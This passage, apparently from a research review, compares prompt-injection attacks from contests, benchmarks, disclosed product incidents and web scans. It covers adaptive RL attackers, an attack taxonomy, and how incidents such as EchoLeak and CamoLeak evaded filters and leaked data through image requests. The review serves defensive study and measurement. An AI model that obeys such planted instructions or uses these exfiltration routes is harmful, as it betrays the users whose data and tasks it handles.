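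The trained attacker hadn't adapted to any of these six models, so the table is also evidence that attacks learned against a strong target transfer to other models. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 14.2% to 61.9%, which shows the effect of adaptation more directly. The retrained attacker then succeeded 45.4% of the time against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, compared with 6.7% before retraining.

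Success against weak targets was again a poor predictor of success against strong ones. An attacker trained first against GPT-4o-mini and then against GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded against Luna only 0.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% when the first target was GPT-5-nano. Yin and colleagues explain that the attacker must succeed at least occasionally against its next target, or it gets no reward to learn from.

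Their fixed attack was a single generic template, and recent contest-winning attacks might have done much better. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would replay recent winning attacks against a model and then run an adaptive attacker on the same model and tasks, with the same number of attempts.

### The case that new attacks recombine old ones

Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough for the adaptive attacks that broke these defences. Against defences trained on known attacks, their reinforcement-learning attacker mostly impersonated system-level instructions, a technique that was also very common in the contests. For defences that rely on added instructions, the researchers found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence.

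The defences therefore failed on new wordings of familiar techniques. This weakens the case for testing robustness with old attacks, but it supports the idea that the techniques behind winning attacks are representative. A developer who knew from contests that models treat forged system text as genuine would have known where to look for the next failure, even if every recorded example had stopped working.

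*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument for jailbreaks and argues that new ones mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. It extracts skills from 32 papers on attacks and condenses them into a dictionary of basic skills, much as PIPETTE does for injections. Combinations of a few entries described unseen attacks fairly well, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Training a model on varied combinations of skills also made it more resistant to attacks it hadn't trained on.

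In LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of technique from successful attacks in the second phase, then use them to write 500 new attacks without feedback. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). Old techniques can therefore produce new attacks that work, at least on the same kind of task. But the researchers didn't compare these attacks with 500 that GPT-5.4 wrote without the list, so the extracted techniques may not be why they worked. The experiment also doesn't rule out future attacks outside the 12 families.

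Some defences seem to generalise across families of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. AdvGuard detected 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms.

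This is a much better result than the detectors in Liu's study achieved, perhaps because all four families had the same goal. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training ones, so AdvGuard might partly have learned to recognise that collection, the kind of shortcut Fomin found. The test also used existing attacks, and nobody tried to evade this particular detector.

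Nasr and colleagues report results that suggest training on a fixed set of attacks won't be enough. They point out that in image recognition, only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness. This doesn't directly contradict *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, which recommends training on new combinations of skills rather than on old examples. But a dictionary of 32 skills, the size PIPETTE uses, allows 201,376 combinations of five, and each can be worded in many ways, so an attack could consist entirely of known skills and still be unlike anything in the training data.

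The hypothesis could also become impossible to refute. With a long enough dictionary and broad enough entries, such as "give a reason for complying", a language model could describe almost any text as a combination of known skills. A fair test would fix the dictionary, and the number of entries each description may use, before the new attacks appear. It would also check whether the dictionary describes later successful attacks better than it describes ordinary, harmless prompts. If it didn't, the dictionary would have explained nothing about attacks.

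The claim about defence needs a separate test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of attacks, one on old attacks and the other on new combinations of the same skills, then let adaptive attackers try to break both. If attackers broke the second copy as often as the first, knowing the skills would not have helped defend against new combinations of them, even if the dictionary described every successful attack perfectly.

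## How contest attacks compare with benchmarks and real incidents

In the one contest that researchers have compared with benchmarks in detail, attackers used forged structure and disguised text far more often than benchmark authors do. Attacks on real products usually combine fewer techniques than contest attacks, and many depend on how the text reaches the model, which contest organisers normally decide in advance.

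### Six classes of attack

PIAtlas, the hierarchy of attacks that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input. The model has to read the text, attribute it to a source, rank it against other instructions, weigh any reasons for complying, judge the request in its situation and choose a form of reply. Each class interferes with one of these steps:

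| Class | What the attacker does | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives a command or cancels earlier ones | Training teaches models to follow instructions, and they separate instructions from data poorly |
| Structural spoofing | Imitates system messages, earlier turns or tool results | Models trust text in the format of their own conversations |
| Obfuscation | Encodes, translates or rewords the instruction | Filters and safety training cover mostly plain text, but models can read much more |
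| Social engineering | Claims authority, urgency or a good reason | Models pick up human responses to social pressure from their training text |
| Scenario framing | Sets up a persona, simulation or fictional world | Models behave differently in different roles |
| Output coercion | Dictates how the reply begins, fixes its format or forbids refusal | A model that has started to comply tends to continue |

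Damianakis and Psounis checked the six classes for gaps by going through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. They placed 779 in at least one class and found that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class, but Damianakis and Psounis made these judgements themselves, and the classes are very broad.

They also merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, leaving 444,498 attack instructions. A language model labelled 8,663 of these and quoted the words that justified each label. This set combined 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks with a random sample of 4,000 instructions from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the email contest. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes.

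### The contest against the benchmarks

The table gives the share of attacks in each class:

| Class | Thirteen benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

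The middle column, calculated from the published shares, leaves out Agent Security Bench (ASB). ASB supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining 400 tool names with only five ways of constructing an attack. Damianakis and Psounis kept LLMail-Inject out of the benchmark totals because of its near-duplicates, and ASB's templates are similarly repetitive.

The differences in structural spoofing and obfuscation are large with or without ASB. The difference in social engineering is much less robust. It falls from 38 points to 15 without ASB, and correcting for labelling errors lowers the contest's share from 67% to 59%. The benchmark result for scenario framing also depends heavily on one source. BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, supplied about 550 of the roughly 630 benchmark templates that use scenario framing.

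Individual benchmarks are narrower than the totals suggest. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, which researchers often use to test agent defences, each cover two to four of the six classes, and none has a template with scenario framing. A defence could therefore score perfectly on all four without facing an attack that uses a persona or a fictional world. Only two of the thirteen sources cover all six classes with genuine injections, and they have just 154 and 20 templates.

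LLMail-Inject covers five classes, counting only those that make up at least 5% of the templates. Scenario framing falls short at 4.3%, but the corrected estimate is 5.3%, with a 95% interval from 3.2% to 8.1%, so its true share could be on either side of the threshold. Contestants explored two classes that benchmarks neglect but made little use of scenario framing.

### What shaped the contest's mix

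These shares describe what contestants tried, not necessarily what worked. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions in the collection achieved their full objective, even though the sample over-represents attacks that got the model to act. The sample came from a pool of about 66,700 submissions that included every first-phase submission known to have triggered the email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 25,323 of those, which would make up 38% of the pool, compared with about 20% of the 127,376 first-phase submissions in the full labelled release.

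Damianakis and Psounis don't appear to give separate shares for the successful attacks. In the IPI Arena, successful attempts had almost the same mix of strategies as all attempts. LLMail-Inject could differ because its attacks also had to get past detectors.

The detectors probably explain much of the obfuscation. In the first phase, 19% of submissions flagged by a defence had triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. Some of the unflagged emails may have been harmless drafts, but contestants who wrote an effective attack often had to disguise it too. In the IPI Arena, which had no separate filters, only 9% of attempts used encoding or obfuscation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because PIAtlas uses a broader definition that includes rewording and translation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 60-point gap.

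The goal may explain why contestants made so little use of fiction. They had to get an assistant to send an ordinary email, which a model has no reason to refuse as harmful. Fiction is more useful in a jailbreak, and Tava's jailbreaking attackers came to rely on it. A class of attack that is rare in one contest may be dominant in another.

LLMail-Inject is the only contest in the labelled set, and all its targets were email assistants. Damianakis and Psounis say their finding about adaptive attackers needs to be repeated on other sources. The full IPI Arena data would be a good test because that contest had 41 goals and no separate filters. If structural spoofing were still common there and obfuscation rare, the detectors would explain the difference much more convincingly.

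### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen attacks on real products, disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, but this is almost automatic, because PIAtlas uses that class for any injection that fits no other. Five also used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion appeared in two each, and obfuscation in one. Some published variants of these attacks added another class.

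None of the attacks needed more than three classes. Four used one, six used two and three used three. This makes them look more like benchmark templates than contest attacks:

| Source | Attacks with only one or two classes |
|---|---|
| Thirteen benchmarks | 77% |
| Disclosed incidents | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 23% |

The contest attacks may have worked with fewer techniques. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so contestants had little reason to remove a forged tag or an appeal to authority that wasn't helping. The counts include every technique in an attack, and learning how many mattered would require removing them one at a time and retesting.

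In many of the incidents, the attack was ingenious in how it got text to the model or data out. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with an email worded as routine instructions to its human recipient, which helped it get past the classifier. Copilot retrieved the email automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything. Copilot's answer then included an image link in a form that the link filter missed, and loading the image sent private data to the attacker through an approved address.

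Other incidents used even simpler text. An attack on the Comet browser hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit post. An attack on ChatGPT Atlas used a string that looked like a web address but failed the browser's validity check, so the browser treated it as a request typed by the user. CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, hid an instruction in a comment that reviewers wouldn't see, then leaked private source code one character at a time through image requests.

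PIAtlas deliberately leaves delivery out of its classes. This keeps the classification clean, but a benchmark could then cover all six classes without testing any of these routes.

The incidents aren't a random sample of attacks either. Damianakis and Psounis credit all thirteen to security companies or independent researchers, so the incidents show what worked against real products rather than what criminals usually do. Attacks with clever delivery are probably also more likely to be disclosed, because a company can fix a faulty link filter within days but learns little from a report that its model sometimes obeys planted instructions.

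### Injections on the open web

Two groups have searched the public web for injections that people planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases. After a review of the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

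Many of the people who planted these injections weren't attackers in the usual sense. In the main archive, website operators had put 81% of the injections on their own sites. An injection can have several purposes, and these were the main ones across the full collection:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from using personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
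| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The techniques were crude. About 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task, and 43% added jailbreak-style language. The injections also seem to have changed very little over time. Among the year-old archived pages that Khodayari and colleagues could check, 66% already contained an injection. A contestant, by contrast, might revise an attack dozens of times in an afternoon.

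The injections were also highly repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. But this overstates how far different people converged on the same wording, because a few sites repeated the same text across many pages. Five of the ten most widespread templates appeared on only one or two hosts each, yet together made up 28% of all injections. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, almost always once per host. Different people may have copied it independently, or one operator or piece of software may have added it to many sites.

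Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. The rate was 3.9% when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received the HTML code, which can reveal that an instruction is hidden. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The format in which a model receives a page can therefore make a large difference even when the injection is the same. However, part of the difference arose because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed when the page was too long for the model.

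Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search of archives that add two to three billion pages a month. Researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI systems away and some requests that AI summaries include useful context. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most of these were crude and looked like experiments.

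Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft attacks that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base.

### Whether real attackers need less

These attacks may be simple because real attackers need less sophistication than contestants do. They can choose a poorly defended product, plant text on thousands of pages and accept a very low success rate. They also don't have to convince a judge that they hid the attack from the user. The disclosed incidents support this explanation, because simple text worked against several widely used products once someone had found a way in.

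The web scans support it much less, because they show that most people who plant injections make little effort but don't show that this is enough. Nobody knows how many of those injections affected a deployed system, and in the controlled test they rarely worked. Google suggests that attackers had little incentive to try harder, since injections seemed difficult and AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably even when compromised. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attacks get cheaper.

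The visible attacks are also a biased sample. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, so it's not surprising that 99% of the injections they found were meant to override the model's task. Their method misses unfamiliar wording, most obfuscation and most languages other than English. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. Both scans exclude private email and documents and cover little social media.

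More sophisticated attacks do exist. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, lists 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections on live websites, including invisible characters, several layers of encoding and instructions split into pieces. One page advertising supposed military glasses contained hidden text aimed at AI systems that review ads. The text imitated a change of system instructions and claimed that a compliance team had already approved the ad. This combines structural spoofing with social engineering, both common in LLMail-Inject.

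Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed advertisement checker. The company also sells protection against these attacks, and a list of 22 techniques doesn't show how common each one is. But the advertisement is good evidence that at least one scammer was using methods familiar from contests by December 2025.

Other scammers have focused on getting their instructions to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, then hid instructions where human visitors wouldn't see them.

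Sampling bias seems the better explanation for the narrow range of techniques in the web scans. The idea that attackers need less is more convincing for the disclosed incidents, where people had a working attack and could see what it required. Google found few of the published data-theft attacks, which is also some evidence of low effort, since attacks with known wording should be easier to find than new ones.

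Researchers could measure part of the bias by running the 3,963-phrase search on attacks from LLMail-Inject, which nobody appears to have tried. If the search found 80% of the successful attacks, the absence of similar ones on the web would be evidence that they are rare there, but if it found only 10%, the scans would provide very little evidence about sophisticated attackers.

### What contest rules leave out

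Contest rules make attacks comparable and verdicts easy to automate, but they also determine what contestants can discover. The two indirect-injection contests with the most detailed public descriptions, the IPI Arena and LLMail-Inject, leave out several things that real attackers can do:

- **Choosing where the text goes.** IPI Arena contestants controlled one marked spot in the data, and LLMail-Inject contestants wrote one email, which reached the model in about 98% of first-phase submissions. Nobody in either contest could have found a flaw like the one in the Atlas address bar.
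- **Finding a way to get data out.** LLMail-Inject gave the assistant an email tool and told contestants to make it send a message. The people behind EchoLeak and CamoLeak had to discover that loading an image could leak data.
- **Reconnaissance.** A real attacker might first have to learn which tools an agent has or the identifier of a particular email, which IPI Arena contestants could mostly read off the screen. LLMail-Inject came slightly closer to real conditions by withholding the tool's exact name.
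- **Attacks over several turns.** In both contests the agent responded to one piece of planted text. An attacker couldn't read its answer and then plant a second message that built on the first. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge did allow several messages when contestants attacked through the chat.
- **Lasting effects.** In one disclosed attack on the OpenClaw agent, a web page got the agent to run a script that planted instructions for later use. A contest that ends after one response can't reward an attack that takes effect the following week.
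- **Goals that aren't on the list.** LLMail-Inject had essentially one goal, and the IPI Arena's 41 were all related to what the agent was already doing. Producing endless nonsense, the most common aim on the open web, would have earned nothing unless it happened to match a listed behaviour.

Some of these rules make an attack easier than it would be in practice, and others make it harder. Dziemian and colleagues describe the IPI Arena's results as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. That seems too strong, since more skilled contestants could have raised the success rates under the same rules.

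Organisers could relax some of the restrictions by offering a choice of entry points or paying for harmful outcomes they hadn't listed, but they would get thinner data and more disputed verdicts. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept to a narrow objective because their contest already had 64 combinations, and further goals would have spread contestants' effort across many more.
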